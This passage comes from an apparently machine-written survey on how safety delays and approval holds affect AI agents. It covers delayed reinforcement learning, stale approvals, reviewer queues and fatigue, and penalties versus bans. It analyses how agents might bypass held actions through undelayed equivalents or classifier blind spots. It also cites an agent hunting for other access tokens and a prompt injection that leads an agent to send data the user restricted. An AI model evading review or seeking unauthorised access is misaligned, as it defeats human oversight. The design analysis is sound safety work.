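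López and Cruz (2026), in *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?*, tested how much the critic's hindsight achieves on its own. Their actor saw only the delayed state, not the actions still pending, while the critic also saw the state in which each action took effect. They used eight control tasks with delays of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, and trained 20 agents for each condition. They summarised performance across all the delays in one score, where 1 would mean matching the best single episode of any algorithm at every delay.

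Compared with ordinary SAC, hindsight raised the score from 0.18 to 0.63 on balancing a pendulum and from 0.03 to 0.24 on HalfCheetah, but the score on reaching fell slightly, from 0.51 to 0.49. The method helped at moderate delays, but it too struggled at 16 steps. When the actor also received its pending actions, the scores rose to 0.86 on the pendulum, 0.41 on HalfCheetah and 0.88 on reaching. Hindsight can help an actor learn which actions tend to work, but it can't replace the information the actor needs when it chooses an action.

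López and Cruz also found that the best algorithm without a delay was often not the best with one. Without a delay, PPO, a policy-gradient method related to the GRPO used for language models, scored about half as much as SAC on Hopper and Walker2d, but it beat both SAC and the hindsight version on those tasks across the range of delays.

Lee and colleagues, who merged augmented states that lead to the same belief, built D²HPG, a version of their method for simulated robots. It trains an undelayed policy on the same kind of matched records, then aligns the delayed policy with it. The method still doesn't need to interact directly with an undelayed environment.

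In an earlier paper from the same group, *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the "conservative agent" waits until the longest possible delay has passed before using each observation. A delay that varies between 1 and 20 steps then becomes a constant delay of 20, so methods for constant delays apply. Under random delays, the agent did about as well as an ordinary agent did when every delay had the maximum length.

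Both papers used the same six robot tasks. The table gives the average share of undelayed performance on the same scale as before. For the first three rows, the shares are calculated from the 2026 paper's returns, with the 2025 paper's random policy as zero.

| Agent | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, ignoring the delay | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| SAC with pending actions | 50% | 39% | 15% |
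| D²HPG | 94% | 84% | 60% |
| Conservative agent (random delays up to this length) | 91% | 81% | 48% |

Ignoring a delay of a quarter of a second or less made an agent nearly useless. Good methods recovered most of the lost performance with a delay of 5 steps, but much less with a delay of 20.

The physics in these simulations is deterministic, so according to theory a delay should barely lower the best achievable return. The losses at 20 steps must therefore come mostly from the difficulty of learning. More training might remove some of them, but the table can't show how much, because Lee and colleagues averaged each agent's scores over the whole million steps of training. An agent that learned slowly but finished at full performance would still get a low share. The 2025 paper lists the same undelayed scores, so it probably used the same average.

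Agents trained under a delay can also score above 100%, the undelayed agent's score. With a delay of 5 steps, D²HPG scored 117% on Ant, a four-legged robot, and the conservative agent scored 112%. A delay can't raise the best achievable return, so the undelayed agent must have been some way short of its best possible policy.

*Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026), which concerns robots whose policies take time to compute each movement, also separates what a delay makes impossible from what it makes hard to learn. It proves that if the best policy loses little from having older information, Q-learning converges to a policy that loses roughly as little. The proof applies to the policy Q-learning eventually reaches, while the experiments stop after a fixed amount of training.

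Methods are hard to compare across papers. Alves Neto says that studies use different kinds of delay, tasks and measures, and that the field has no standard benchmark. On Walker2d, for example, D²HPG scored 35% with a delay of 20 steps, while direct forecasting scored 64% with a delay of 32. But direct forecasting learned from recordings of undelayed runs, so its higher score doesn't show that it is the better method.

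### When the length of the wait is unknown

Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2025) point out in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* that treating every delay as the longest one is wasteful if most are short. An approval prompt might usually take a minute and occasionally a day. An agent that always planned for the longest delay would choose actions for a state a day ahead, even when approval would take only a minute.

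In one method, the agent sends the robot a table of actions, with one row for each possible arrival time. If the table takes three steps to arrive, the robot uses the third row, which also includes actions for later steps in case the next table is late. The agent therefore doesn't need to know the delay when it chooses actions. In tests on simulated robots, including some with delays recorded from a WiFi network, this method earned higher average returns than methods for constant delays on every task but one.

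### Agents that meet a delay only after training

All these agents trained under the delay they were tested with, or on data adapted to it. If an engineer instead adds a delay after training, the agent's performance depends on whether its existing policy still works under that delay.

*Mind the Execution Gap* tested this with TD-MPC2, an algorithm that plans by simulating sequences of actions in a learned model. Each figure in the table is the average return of five trained agents on a task in which a two-legged robot must walk.

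| Delay in training | No delay in use | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 965 | 603 | 306 | 194 |
| Always 2 steps | 118 | 373 | 512 | 379 |
| Random | 896 | 812 | 558 | 337 |

A two-step delay cut the return of an agent trained without delay by 68%. Training with that delay recovered part of the loss, but the agent then did very badly when the delay was removed because it had adapted to one particular delay. The Delayed-Q agent, by contrast, improved under a shorter delay.

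Training with random delays worked best overall. It kept 93% of the undelayed return and, at a delay of two steps, did slightly better than training with exactly that delay. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) also trained agents with random delays of 0 to 20 steps, then tested them with delays of 0 to 10 and 10 to 20 steps. An agent that tracked when each observation was made did much better with the shorter delays and stayed stable with the longer ones. An agent given a stack of its recent observations got much worse with the longer delays.

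An engineer can also correct for a delay without retraining. TD-MPC2 plans several actions ahead but normally sends only the first. *Mind the Execution Gap* had it send the whole plan, so that when a new command was late, the robot could continue with the latest plan it had received. Across three robots, with random delays and lost or reordered commands, this raised the average return from 28% to 73% of its undelayed level.

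The correction could also do harm. It didn't help the walking robot at a constant delay of two steps, and at three steps it lowered the return from 194 to 84. For the agent trained with a two-step delay, the correction cut the return at that delay from 512 to 39. The researchers suspect that this agent had already learned to choose its actions for a later moment, so the correction compensated for the delay a second time.

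A second algorithm, DreamerV3, updates its estimate of the state of the world from its previous action and the latest observation. Under a delay, the command it last issued may differ from the action that produced the observation. Telling the agent which action had been carried out improved its predictions and returns under random delays if it had trained on records of executed actions, but didn't reliably help if it had trained on records of its commands. The agent therefore has to receive the same kind of action information in use as its training log recorded.

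In robotics, agents usually have plenty of undelayed data to learn from but must work under a delay. Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization*, observe that simulators and recorded runs rarely include the delays of real machines. Their method learns only from undelayed recordings and trains the predictor and the policy together. This is because a policy trained only on true states can fail when given slightly wrong predictions, and its mistakes then lead to states that are even harder to predict.

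Delayed-Q has been compared with the Smith predictor, a 1957 method still common in industry. An engineer designs a controller for a machine as if it had no delay, and a model of the machine then predicts its present state to make up for the delay. Delayed-Q divides the work in much the same way.

The walking-robot experiment also suggests that when an engineer adds a safety delay late, the agent may keep choosing the same actions and get worse results from them. A drop in performance therefore wouldn't mean that the agent had learned to avoid the delayed action. A language-model agent might cope better if it can read about the delay, but these experiments don't test that.

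### Does the agent's strategy change?

A score can't show whether an agent has become more cautious. A robot that earns 60% of its undelayed return may be trying the same fast gait and falling more often, or it may have settled on a slower, steadier one. None of the experiments above measured this difference. *At Human Speed* expresses the hope that human limits would lead agents to more interesting strategies, but it reports only wins and rewards.

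An agent's caution under a delay could fade as its predictions improve. In the earlier example of the idle volume, a uniform delay made the safe action the better choice because the agent was less sure of the result. If the safe action, S, always earns 7, and R earns 10 when the agent has predicted the state correctly and nothing otherwise, the agent should choose S until its predictions are right more than 70% of the time.

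*A Neural Active Inference Model of Perceptual-Motor Learning* (2022) reports the closest measured case, a simulated driving task in which an agent controls a vehicle's speed to intercept a moving target. When the researchers made the vehicle respond more slowly to the pedal, the agent intercepted the target less often but timed its approach closer to the target's actual average arrival time. They took this as a sign that the agent had begun to anticipate the target's movement, because reacting to its current speed no longer worked.

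This is some evidence that a slow response changes how an agent approaches a task as well as how well it does. But a sluggish pedal starts to act at once and builds to its full effect, whereas a delayed action does nothing until the delay ends. The change was also towards anticipation, which is different from caution. To detect caution, an experimenter would have to count how often agents attempt a risky move at each delay, separately from how often it succeeds, and repeat the count as training continues.

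## What changes in the world during the wait?

If nothing relevant changes while an action waits, the delay only makes the action happen later. But an action that was safe when somebody approved it can be harmful by the time it takes effect if the world has changed in between.

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may approve insurance payouts below $5,000 without a senior reviewer. The agent approves a $4,800 claim, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which needs senior approval. The first approval was correct, but it is now stale because it no longer covers the payment. In a similar case from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), a vendor is blocked after somebody approves its invoice but before the money leaves.

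Bhadane and colleagues also replayed 42 scripted cases, and in 15 of them a later event invalidated an approval. They wrote the cases to demonstrate their control system, so the proportion doesn't indicate how often approvals become invalid in practice.

### How long an approval stays valid

Suppose that at every step there is a probability p of a change that makes the action wrong, and that nothing later makes it right again. An approval is then still valid after d steps with probability

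(1 − p)ᵈ

If the environment has an independent probability p of changing at each step, the chance that it stays the same throughout a delay of d steps is (1 − p)^d. With p = 0.05 and a delay of 7 steps, this is about 70%. For a 48-hour hold with one-hour steps, it is about 9% at p = 0.05 and 95% at p = 0.001. An action held that long may therefore still be appropriate for an archive that nobody uses, but it will probably be out of date for a busy database.

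The age of an approval depends on when the reviewer checked the state. If the reviewer checks the current state at step 5 of a 7-step hold, the approval is 2 steps old when the action takes effect, and 90% of such approvals are still valid. The agent's decision is 7 steps old by then, no matter when the reviewer checks.

Some changes also reverse. If a volume goes in and out of use, with a 5% chance of switching at each step, it has a 74% chance of being in its original state after 7 steps. That chance never falls below half, however long the delay.

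### A reason to avoid the wait without discounting

The factor (1 − p)ᵈ has the same form as the discount γᵈ. Suppose training doesn't discount rewards, and the risky action R earns 10 if it is still right when it takes effect and nothing otherwise. With p = 0.05, R is worth 10 × 0.95ᵈ, as it was with a discount factor of 0.95. The agent should again switch to the undelayed equivalent U at 3 steps or, if U is unavailable, to the safe action S at 7. Leaving time out of the reward therefore doesn't necessarily remove the agent's reason to avoid a delay.

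The reason is stronger if a stale action does damage that the reward counts:

| Delay | Still valid | R if a stale action earns 0 | R if a stale action earns −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 step | 95% | 9.50 | 9.00 |
| 2 steps | 90% | 9.03 | 8.05 |
| 3 steps | 86% | 8.57 | 7.15 |
| 4 steps | 81% | 8.15 | 6.29 |
| 7 steps | 70% | 6.98 | 3.97 |

With the penalty, U becomes the better choice at 2 steps and S at 4. U has a real advantage because it acts on the state the agent has just seen. Training an agent to avoid damage from stale actions could therefore make it more likely to bypass the review.

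If the damage doesn't affect the reward, the agent's incentives don't change. An agent that gets a reward of 10 for freeing disk space, whatever the volume contains by then, will keep choosing R, and the owner of the data will bear the loss.

A changing world also makes early requests less useful. If nothing changes, an agent with 7 steps of notice can start R in advance and earn the full 10. With p = 0.05, it averages 6.98 if it sends the request and then ignores it. If it keeps watching, withdraws the request when the deletion becomes wrong, and uses S instead, it averages 9.1. An agent that waits until the need arises and then chooses between U and S averages 8.4. These figures assume that withdrawing a request carries no penalty and that stale actions earn nothing.

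### Approvals that expired in simulation

*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured how quickly approvals become outdated in five simulated self-adjusting systems, including a wireless sensor network and an online marketplace. A fixed rule decided whether each proposed action was acceptable. In the sensor network, for example, packet loss could be at most 10%. The researchers then reapplied the rule to the same action in the state recorded several steps later.

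After eight steps, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals that had been correct were no longer valid. If approvals had expired at a constant rate, p would be between about 0.4% and 3.5% per step.

The rate was not always constant, however. The researchers also counted every change of verdict, including changes from unacceptable to acceptable. In the marketplace, these changes rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. In the sensor network and one other system, they were already near 48% after one step and hardly rose after that, so cutting the delay from eight steps to one would have done little to reduce them.

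These figures come from replaying recorded runs. They don't show how the systems would have developed if somebody had actually held the actions back.

Shraga and colleagues also estimated how long each approval would last by dividing the distance to the limit by the recent speed of change. If packet loss is 4 percentage points below its limit and has been moving by 1 point per step, the approval should last about 4 steps. Rejecting approvals that were expected to expire during the delay reduced the share that went stale to between 0% and 1.8%. In the sensor network, this left the average reward unchanged at −960, whereas rejecting every approval beyond a fixed age lowered it to −1,200. They compared rewards only in that system, but the result suggests a safe waiting time depends on the situation as well as the type of action.

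### Games and disasters that don't pause

In several benchmarks, the environment keeps changing while a language-model agent thinks. The delay comes from the model's own reasoning, so the model can shorten it by thinking less, which it can't do with an imposed delay. These benchmarks still show how sound decisions fail when they take effect late.

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, introduced RealtimeBench, a set of 180 tasks in six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. While the model decides, the game continues with the model's previous command. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure progress towards a target. The researchers ran the same 60 test tasks with the game paused during each decision and with it running:

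| Model | Average response time | Score when paused | Score when running |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 19 seconds | 43.9 | 1.5 |
| Jev | 0.5 seconds | 28.3 | 13.5 |

Jev is a fast model that scores a list of possible actions instead of writing out its reasoning. It did worse than GPT-6.1-sol in five of the six games when they paused during the wait, but scored nine times as much when they kept running. Jev's own score was still about half of what it had been in the paused games.

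In one game of Snake, the model chose to turn left, which was safe at the time. Its response took 824 milliseconds, but the snake moved every 667 milliseconds. The snake therefore moved down one square before turning, and the turn took it into a deadly object.

Pan and colleagues distinguish a model's response time from the "action age", which is the time from the observation to when the action takes effect. A safety hold increases the action age even if the model responds instantly.

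Jev scored about the same in one game, Bird, whether the game was paused or running. In Bird, the model chose a whole schedule of wing flaps in advance, which may have protected it from delays, although the researchers didn't test this explanation.

*Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated fires, floods and high winds, in which an agent has to rescue valuable objects. An object loses half its value if damaged and all of it if destroyed. The simulator runs at 30 frames per second, so after a 2-second decision it advances 60 frames while the agent stands still. The scores below are the average share of value rescued across the three hazards.

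| Agent | Seconds per decision | Actions per run | Score when paused | Score when moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.0 | 26 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.5 | 11 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 9 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.1 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of all the agents when the world was paused, and its score dropped the most when the world moved. GPT-3.5's score dropped the least among the language models, and the fixed-rule agent's score didn't drop at all.

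The slower agents acted on older information and also had time for fewer actions, so these results mix two effects. Only the effect of older information would apply to a non-blocking safety delay. A test that gave every agent the same number of actions would separate the two effects.

Zheng and colleagues recovered much of the loss, scoring 0.44 in the moving world, with an agent that acts immediately from a prepared plan while a language model checks it in the background. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in three games that advance after the model has written a set number of tokens. Cutting that number from 32,000 to 4,000 lowered the average score of an agent that planned at length from 0.92 to 0.05, but lowered the score of an agent that planned and reacted in parallel only from 0.90 to 0.58.

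### Training in a world that moves

None of those agents had trained in the moving environment. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model to allow for that movement. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters to play versions of Snake and Frogger, in which a frog must cross a road without being hit. One version of the model trained in games that paused until it answered, and another in games that moved on after a set number of tokens, which started at 1,600 and fell during training.

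They then made the games faster, from one move per 400 tokens to one per 50. The model trained in a moving world lost 18% of its reward on the kinds of task it had practised and 31% on new ones. At the highest speed, the model trained in a waiting world lost at least 97%.

The researchers also separated the agents' failures by action, such as stepping in front of a car, from failures by inaction, such as being hit while still thinking. The table shows results at the highest speed on a Frogger task not used in training.

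| Training | Failed by action | Failed by inaction | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| World waits | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed cap on reasoning per move | 75.8% | 0% | 24.2% |
| World moves | 11.7% | 19.0% | 69.3% |

The model trained in a world that waited for it learned to choose good moves, but not in time. The capped model always answered in time but was often wrong. The third model learned to balance the risk of answering late against the risk of answering wrongly.

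Part of the improvement came from showing the model new states while it was reasoning. In Snake, this raised its score on familiar tasks from 0.56 to 0.94 at one move per 200 tokens, but by only 0.05 at one move per 50 tokens. These results support letting an agent see what changes during a safety delay, though the benefit may depend on how much time it has to react.

The experiment is good evidence that training can make a language model adjust its behaviour when acting late leads to worse results, at least in small games. Under an imposed hold, the agent couldn't make R faster by thinking less, so the same pressure to act in time could push it towards U instead. Schneider and colleagues didn't offer their agents such a choice.

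### Shields that allow for the worst case

A safety shield is a program that checks each action an agent chooses and replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, built shields for agents that see the world late. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. An engineer writes a model of everything the environment could do and marks the unsafe states.
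2. An algorithm finds the actions after which the agent can still avoid every unsafe state, whatever the environment does.
3. To allow for a delay, the algorithm considers every state the world could have reached since the last observation, given the actions already pending. It keeps only the actions that are safe in all of them.
4. If the agent chooses any other action, the shield substitutes a safe one.

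In a driving simulation, researchers assumed that a pedestrian could move 1 metre in each half-second step. With a delay of 3 steps, the pedestrian could be 3 metres from where the car last detected them, so the shield had to brake earlier. The shields prevented collisions in every scenario tested, but they often braked for dangers that never arose because they had to allow for the worst possible behavior.

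A gridworld test measured how much this caution lowers performance. A robot collected treasures for 2,000 steps while a child chased it, and the shield had to prevent the two from colliding.

| Delay | Treasures collected | Interventions by the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 step | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 steps | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 steps | 26.8 | 122.0 |

With a delay of 3 steps, the robot collected 37% fewer treasures and there were 34% more interventions. The delay also increased the time needed to compute the shield, which in the pedestrian scenario rose from 0.8 seconds without a delay to 119 seconds with a delay of 3 steps.

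The safety guarantee holds only if the model covers everything the environment can do and the delay never exceeds its assumed maximum. This kind of shield also treats all possible changes the same, however unlikely they are. If customers could write important data to a volume during a 48-hour hold on its deletion, the shield would block the deletion even if the chance of such a write were one in a million.

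The robot followed a fixed program, so the experiment doesn't show how a learning agent would respond to the shield. Because a shield overrides the agent's actions, Langlois and Everitt's results suggest that the response would depend on the learning algorithm.

### When the overseer's response is late

The overseer can also be delayed instead of the agent. In *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, Itkin (2026) simulated 240 agents that chose at every step between loyal, moderate and radical behavior. Radical behavior brought the largest reward but also the largest punishment. The probability of punishment rose with an alarm level, which measured how radical the population had been some steps earlier.

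Itkin ran each setting 50 times with Q-learning agents. A run counted as "runaway" if the proportion of radical agents exceeded 40% at some point in the second half. The share of runaway runs rose from 10% without a delay to 72% with a delay of 30 steps. The term "runaway" is somewhat misleading, because the proportion rose and fell within limits and its average never exceeded 30%.

A second experiment, with an overseer that responded less abruptly, compared three kinds of agent:

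| Delay | Fixed behavior | Reacts to the current alarm | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0% runaway | 0% | 10% |
| 4 steps | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 steps | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 20 steps | 0% | 96% | 66% |

The reactive agents were stable in every run without a delay. With a delay, they became radical whenever the alarm was low, and the overseer noticed too late, so many agents had already misbehaved by the time punishment increased. They then retreated, the alarm fell, and the cycle began again. Q-learning agents did better because their value estimates retained some memory of past punishments.

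Itkin also derived the delay at which a simplified version of the system becomes unstable:

Δ_c = π / (2C x*(1 − x*) g′)

Here C is how much an agent loses when punished, x* is the proportion of radical agents at which the gains and expected punishments balance, and g′ is how steeply the probability of punishment rises at that point. A steeper response makes the system unstable at a shorter delay. The full simulation showed the same tendency. With a delay of 15 steps, the share of runaway runs rose from 16% under the most gradual response to 64% under the steepest.

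Itkin recommends reducing the overseer's delay. Holding the agents' actions can also offset that delay, without making the overseer any faster. Suppose the overseer takes 5 steps to respond. Without a hold, a harmful action has already been in effect for 5 steps when the response arrives. With a hold of d steps, it has been in effect for max(0, 5 − d) steps, so a hold of 5 steps or more lets the overseer stop the action before it takes effect.

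A hold helps only if the reviewer looks at requests. An overseer who waits for signs of damage, as in the simulation, gains nothing from a hold, because it delays the damage along with the action.

A hold might not stop the agents' behavior from oscillating either. They would still learn of each rejection several steps after making the request, so reactive agents could alternate between sending many risky requests and sending few, but the reviewer could prevent the harmful ones from taking effect. This is an inference from the timing, and Itkin's simulation didn't include held actions.

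In a changing world, the hold also should not be much longer than the review. If the reviewer judges the state at the time of the request and p is 0.05, an approval is still valid 77% of the time after a 5-step hold, but only 36% after a 20-step hold.

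## What this implies for the design of safety delays

A safety delay gives a reviewer time to stop a risky action, and it can also discourage the agent from choosing that action. These purposes can require different delay lengths. In the three-action example, an agent whose training counts waiting time switches from the registered action R to its undelayed equivalent U when the delay reaches 3 steps, so a delay meant for review should last at most 2. A delay meant to move the agent to the safe action S has to last 7 steps, and it works only if U is delayed too.

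### How long to wait

Most of the time a reviewer needs is spent getting to the request. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model human review as a queue. With one reviewer, the average wait before a review starts is

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m

Here ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that requests take up, m is the average length of a review, and c² measures how much that length varies. The table assumes that reviews average 10 minutes and that c² = 1. The last column also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution and that the reviewer takes requests in order.

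| Reviewer busy | Average wait before review | 95% of reviews finish within |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| 80% | 40 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 90% | 90 minutes | 5 hours |
| 95% | 190 minutes | 10 hours |

Suppose each step in the example lasts an hour. If the reviewer is busy half the time, a delay of 1 step covers 95% of requests and the agent keeps using R. If the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, the delay has to be 3 steps, and the agent moves to U. Adding a second reviewer would then be safer than lengthening the delay. Office hours also matter, because a 48-hour hold that starts on Friday evening ends on Sunday evening, when nobody may be at work.

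Discouraging the action also shortens the queue. If the agent halved its requests, a reviewer who had been busy 90% of the time would be busy 45% of the time, and the average wait would fall from 90 minutes to about 8. But the queue would shorten just as much if the agent had switched to U, so a short queue is not evidence that the delay works.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load per reviewer. When the load exceeds it, the system must add latency, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Extra latency reduces the load only if agents then send fewer requests. A blocking delay makes them send fewer because an agent can't send another request while it waits, but a non-blocking delay may not.

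A developer can also use a short delay for review and a separate penalty during training for deterrence. If R and U both have a delay of 1 step, subtracting a little more than 2.5 points for each request makes S the best choice.

### What reviewers do with the time

More time doesn't guarantee a more careful review. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of the reviewers' reviews to the last. The code probably spent the extra hours in a queue. The agents may also have improved over the seven months studied, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

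Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test. During a coding session, the experimenters replaced the command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Of 1,053 paid testers, 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own classifier, and the testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they weren't working on their own projects.

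In real use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. They may pay more attention to a few large decisions than to a stream of small ones, though they also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

The information shown to the reviewer also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A malicious note leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know what went into the file.

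In their experiment, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about such requests. Each volunteer used one of four screens, and half of the requests were unsafe.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a history log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
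| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The third screen showed the history log together with the user's original restriction, so the history may not account for all of the improvement. After adjustment, the fourth screen did 7.9 percentage points better than the third, but this advantage is uncertain because the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Real reviewers also see far fewer unsafe requests, which makes it easier for them to approve requests out of habit. Still, the better screens added less than half a minute to a decision, so showing the history requires little extra delay.

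Prompts often lack this information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, for example because it named a script without showing what it would do.

Sending every action to a human reviewer may let more dangerous ones through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. The share of dangerous actions that got through was 42% when 64% of all actions were sent for review, and 57% when all of them were. This increase follows from the assumed fatigue. The 64% figure also isn't a target for ordinary work, because two-thirds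 of the 125 test actions needed approval or blocking. The result still suggests that early requests carry a risk, since an agent that asks for many deletions it won't need uses up the reviewer's attention.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests that developers plant known errors among the requests to check whether reviewers are still paying attention, and give a reviewer who misses them a break, different work or more training. It also warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adds that the system should block the planted actions before they can do damage.

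### Listing actions by name or by effect

Lists of command names are easy to write but leave gaps. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had, by June 2026, written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every command that starts Python or Node, and those programs can do almost anything a shell can. A register that names only the deletion command leaves a similar gap, because Python and Node can also delete files.

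The classifier described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* judges actions by their effects. If an agent writes a dangerous command into a file and then runs the file, the classifier is instructed to evaluate what the file does. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls, which Anthropic counted as false alarms, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. If such a classifier decided which actions to delay, an agent trained against it with waiting time in its reward could learn to use the kinds of action it reliably misses to get the same effects without the delay.

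The effects listed in the register should also be specific. Turan had a language model play three different reviewers and label the 125 actions as each one. Their agreement was only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. "This volume stops existing" would therefore be a better entry than "any risky change" because it leaves less room for disagreement.

The delay is most reliable when it is built into the resource itself. If the storage system holds every deletion, the delay applies whether the request comes from a dashboard, an API or a script. Railway moved in this direction when it extended its 48-hour hold to the API. The register would still need to cover overwriting, which destroys data without deleting the volume.

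### What happens during the wait

A non-blocking delay usually gives the agent less reason to leave R. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which the tool immediately returns a reference number and an estimated wait, the agent carries on, and the system notifies it of the decision. The system also saves the exact request, so the command that runs is the one the reviewer approved. A blocking delay makes more sense if the next steps depend on the result, or if reviewers need agents to slow down.

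The world can change after a request is saved, so the system should check again just before execution. For a deletion, it could look for data written since the approval and return the request to a reviewer if it finds any. If each step has a 5% chance of such a change and reviewers decide at the start of a 7-step hold, about 30% of requests will be returned. A reviewer who was busy 80% of the time would then have more work than they could finish. With a 2-step hold, only about 10% would be returned, and the reviewer would be busy 88% of the time.

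The developer also has to decide what happens if nobody responds. *ZeroGate* (2026) says an expired wait must never turn into automatic approval, whereas Railway's hold deletes the volume unless somebody cancels. Railway's approach is reasonable for catching users' own mistakes, but if an agent requests the deletions, they would go through unreviewed whenever the reviewer is overloaded. Refusing expired requests is safer, though it lowers the value of R, as cancellations do.

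### Whether to train with the delay in place

An agent that trains under the delay can learn to schedule its requests well, but it can also learn to use U. A developer who wants the delay only to allow time for review should keep waiting time out of the training reward. With some algorithms, a training log of executed actions would have a similar effect. A developer who wants the delay to act as a deterrent has to include waiting time in the reward, and should first close off U in the training environment.

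If the agent trains under the delay, the length of the delay should vary. Approval times vary in practice, and simulated robots coped better overall after training with random delays than with one fixed delay, though those delays applied to every action.

Leaving the delay out of training avoids teaching the agent to get around it, but doesn't guarantee that the agent won't try. Anthropic describes an agent that hit an authentication error and began searching through settings and files for other access tokens. A deployed agent might react to a long hold the same way. The tool's documentation should at least state how long the hold lasts and that the agent must not look for a way around it.

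### Delays, penalties and bans

A penalty subtracts points from the training reward whenever the agent uses R, while a ban prevents the agent from using R at all. A penalty of just over 3 points deters the agent about as much as a 7-step delay, but gives nobody time to review the action. A penalty also works only through training, whereas a delay or ban restricts a deployed agent as soon as the developer imposes it.

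| | Delay on R | Penalty on R | Ban on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Depends on how training counts time | Depends on a number the developer chooses | Complete for R |
| Agent moves to U, if available | From 3 steps | Above 1 point | Always |
| Legitimate uses of R | Late, but most go ahead | Only where R is worth the penalty | None |
| Ease of measurement | Hard, because clocks, reviewers and changes in the world all matter | Easier, because the penalty is in points | Easiest for R, but U still needs counting |

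Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trained agents to gather resources in a game where many of the possible commands were invalid. They either penalized invalid commands or masked them, which means setting their probability to almost zero. On the smallest map, agents scored 40 with a penalty of 0.01 and 30 with a penalty of 0.1. A penalty of 1 seems to have discouraged exploration, and agents trained with it scored nothing. On the three larger maps, no penalized agent averaged more than 1, while the masked agents scored 40.

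But masking didn't teach the agents to avoid invalid commands. When the researchers removed the mask after training on the largest map, the average score fell to 17, and agents chose an invalid unit about 150 times in an episode of at most 200 steps. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger drop in the game Craftax, from 45.6 to −0.9. Developers therefore can't assume that an agent trained under a ban will behave well once the ban is lifted.

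Letting agents learn from failure instead also caused a problem. In Craftax, the command to go down a staircase is useful but fails almost everywhere on the map. Agents without a mask learned to avoid it even at a staircase, where its probability fell from about 2.3% to below 0.01% and took over 100 million frames to recover. A penalty on deleting live databases could similarly make an agent reluctant to delete old test data. In both studies, the invalid actions achieved nothing, so the agents had no reason to look for another way to get the same result. The experiments are therefore evidence about learning and legitimate work, but not about whether agents would substitute other actions for delayed ones.

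A delay suits actions that are often legitimate but hard to undo, while a ban suits effects that are never legitimate. Claude Code's automatic mode, for example, bans sending secrets outside the organisation.

### A test with four measures

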